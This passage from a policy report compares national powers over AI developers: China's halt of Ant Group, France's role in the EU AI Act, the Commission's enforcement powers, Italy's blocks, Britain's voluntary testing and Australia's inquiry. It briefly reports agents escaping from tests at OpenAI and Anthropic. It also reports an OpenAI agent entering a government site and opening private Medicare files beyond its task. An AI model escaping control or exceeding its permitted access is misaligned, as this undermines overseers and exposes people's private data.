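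Most of these measures protect secrets, as the White House's orders to OpenBrain do in *AI 2027*. None is known to have stopped a training run because of what the model might do.

### The halt of Ant Group's listing

The clearest evidence that Beijing can stop a favoured company is that it halted Ant Group's share sale. Ant, an affiliate of Alibaba, ran the payment app Alipay and arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. State funds had invested in it, and the Shanghai stock exchange had taken less than a month to approve its application to sell shares. Ant planned to raise about $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, which would have been the largest share sale in history.

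On 24 October Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. They summoned him and two other executives on 2 November. The same day, they published draft rules that would have required online lenders to put up at least 30% of the money for loans made jointly with banks. Ant usually put up far less. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, citing the meeting and the changed rules. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had made the decision himself. Ant later had to reorganise under closer financial supervision, and Ma gave up control of it in 2023.

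Ant did not challenge the suspension in court. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's measures against it, and a judge temporarily blocked them 17 days later. Chinese companies can sue government agencies, but China's courts answer to the Communist Party and are very unlikely to overrule its leader on a matter this important. A Chinese halt would therefore face fewer legal obstacles than an American one.

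Beijing may be less willing to halt DeepSeek than it was to act against Ant. Ant's lending could have spread losses through the banks, and suspending it did not put China behind in a technological race. Halting DeepSeek would help American developers, just as officials in Washington fear that slowing their own companies would help China. The campaign against technology companies that followed the Ant decision also damaged investors' confidence, which the government later tried to restore. Ma was in the audience when Xi met Liang and other executives in 2025.

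The race with the United States has probably made China less likely to halt an AI developer, even though Chinese law would make it easy. The evidence is incomplete, because Beijing could tell a company to stop and outsiders might never know. Xi could also change his mind after a serious accident, and a company that relied on his support would then have very little legal protection.

### Mistral and the negotiation of the European AI Act

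A national leader in the European Union who wants to protect a company has to persuade other governments and the European Parliament. France faced this constraint in late 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Parliament wanted binding rules for makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

In November France, Germany and Italy proposed a lighter approach they called "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would publish information about their models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology, and that strict rules would hold back European companies.

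Mistral, a Paris company founded that April, had an obvious stake in the outcome. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was a shareholder and adviser and campaigned publicly against strict rules for models. Germany had its own developer to consider, Aleph Alpha. Mistral gave France a specific company to defend, but its lobbying only partly explains the proposal, since all three governments were also worried about Europe's general weakness in technology.

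The three countries had about 47% of the EU's population. Blocking a law in the Council, where national governments vote, takes at least four countries that together have more than 35% of its population, so the three needed only one more. They compromised instead, and negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. All 27 governments approved the text in February 2024, although President Emmanuel Macron had complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

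The final Act kept binding rules and fines but divided general-purpose models into two groups. Every provider of such a model must publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Providers must also document their models, though most open models are exempt. Stricter duties apply to models that could pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply, which preserves part of what the three governments had wanted.

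The threshold suited Mistral in 2023 because the models thought to exceed it were American. But a weaker law would also have helped OpenAI and Google, since the Act applies to anyone who sells a model in the EU. Some members of Parliament complained about this in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was also investing in the company.

French support for Mistral therefore weakened the Act without defeating it. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other business leaders in asking the European Commission for a two-year delay. The duties on general-purpose models took effect the next month anyway, and Mistral signed the code of practice.

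### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It now has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office:

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
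| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the model or its source code | None known |
| 93 | Tell a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None known |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Although the Act describes the measures in Article 93 as requests, a provider that ignores one risks a fine. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion, far more than under New York's new law. A provider can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

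The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

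The Commission was especially interested in the agents that had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. It found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself.

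The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, after sending each company two requests, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said that by early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both. The sources expected a decision that month or in January. Publicly, the Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the answers.

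A formal case would test how far the Act applies to a developer's research. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether it covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents were being tested or trained when they broke out. But it also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

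That argument is stronger for a model already on sale in Europe than for an experimental one that never leaves the laboratory. If the Commission wins, it could punish an American company for unsafe work done in America, using access to the European market as leverage, but it could not send anyone into an American data centre to stop a training run. A developer could also refuse to change its methods and sell its new models only outside Europe, though it would lose customers in a market of about 450 million people.

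### Italy's blocks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

A regulator that controls only one national market can still act quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train ChatGPT and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users the same day.

The authority is independent of the government, and it did not withdraw its decision when Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini publicly called it disproportionate. OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April, after giving people more information about how it used their data, letting them object to the use of that data in training and asking users to confirm their age. The block lasted 28 days, ten days longer than the American controls on Fable 5, but it affected only one country, and OpenAI went on training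 models and serving customers elsewhere.

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority rejected this, ordered them to stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy.

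OpenAI had a reason to negotiate because it wanted its Italian customers back, but DeepSeek had little business in Italy to lose. DeepSeek had also published its models' weights, so Italians could still run them on their own computers or use them through other companies. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reported in October that the United States had banned DeepSeek in federal agencies. That ban has the same limitation, because it can protect government data from servers in China but has no effect on DeepSeek's research.

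### Britain's voluntary testing

Britain has unusually good access to foreign developers' models but almost no legal power over them. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models before release, by agreement with the companies. In a May 2026 debate published by Westminster Brief, a minister called the institute one of the only laboratories in the world that had worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models.

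The arrangement works only as long as companies cooperate. The institute is not a regulator, so a company can disagree with its findings and release a model anyway. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law, including no right to examine models, no compulsory incident reports and no power to stop a dangerous deployment.

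The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a separate regulator, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator could pause high-risk training, prohibit a deployment and suspend a service. A British power to pause training would be of limited use at present because, as the committee observed, most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China. Google DeepMind is the main exception. It employs many of its researchers in London, so a British regulator could question them and inspect their offices, even if their models are trained in data centres abroad.

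Prime Minister Andy Burnham went less far at the end of November. He said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without people, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He asked companies to be open about the risks, offered them the institute's help with testing, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Without a law, he had to rely on persuasion. If Parliament made access compulsory, the institute's testers might also lose some of the companies' goodwill.

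### Australia's inquiry into OpenAI

In June 2026, when Australia also had no specific law on frontier AI, an OpenAI agent got into a government website. The agent, which had been assigned to collect public-health data, visited three government sites and opened private files containing general statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI did not notice until August. It told the government in September, through a low-level public email address, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week earlier but received no formal warning.

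Australian police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, but a parliamentary committee with members from both main parties questioned OpenAI in October. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He said OpenAI would support compulsory incident reports, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

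A week later the committee recommended placing independent experts inside the leading companies. It also wanted companies that train models in Australia to give the country's security agencies early access to new ones. On 10 November the government promised compulsory safety standards and a new regulator to enforce them. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review, including one to consider making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent harm by an AI system. It released the recommendations but not the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Legislation might pass in early 2027, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

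OpenAI could avoid the condition on training by training its models outside Australia. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (Piper Alderman, 2026) explains that the committee's final report partly addressed this by suggesting that companies training abroad could satisfy the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. An evaluator in America or Britain would do the checking for Australia. But the American member of that network, CAISI, answers to the Commerce Secretary, so Australia's access to what happens inside an American developer could depend on the same president whose reluctance it was trying to get around.

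### American pressure on foreign regulators

The US government can also punish a foreign government for acting against an American company. Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and he threatened tariffs after it fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025. That December, the US trade representative's office warned that it might impose restrictions or fees on European companies in return, and it named Mistral, France's leading AI developer, among them. Mistral could therefore suffer if the EU acted against OpenAI.

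Some evidence suggests that the pressure delays decisions. Reuters reported that the Commission briefly held back the 2025 Google fine while its trade commissioner worried about American tariffs on European cars. In Britain, the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed an AI bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. But the pressure has not stopped enforcement altogether, and in July 2026 the Commission imposed another €890 million in penalties on Google under its digital competition law.

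Bloomberg noted that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension. The White House could object even if it liked neither company, because a European order to withdraw Claude would look like an attack on the American industry that Trump has promised to keep ahead.
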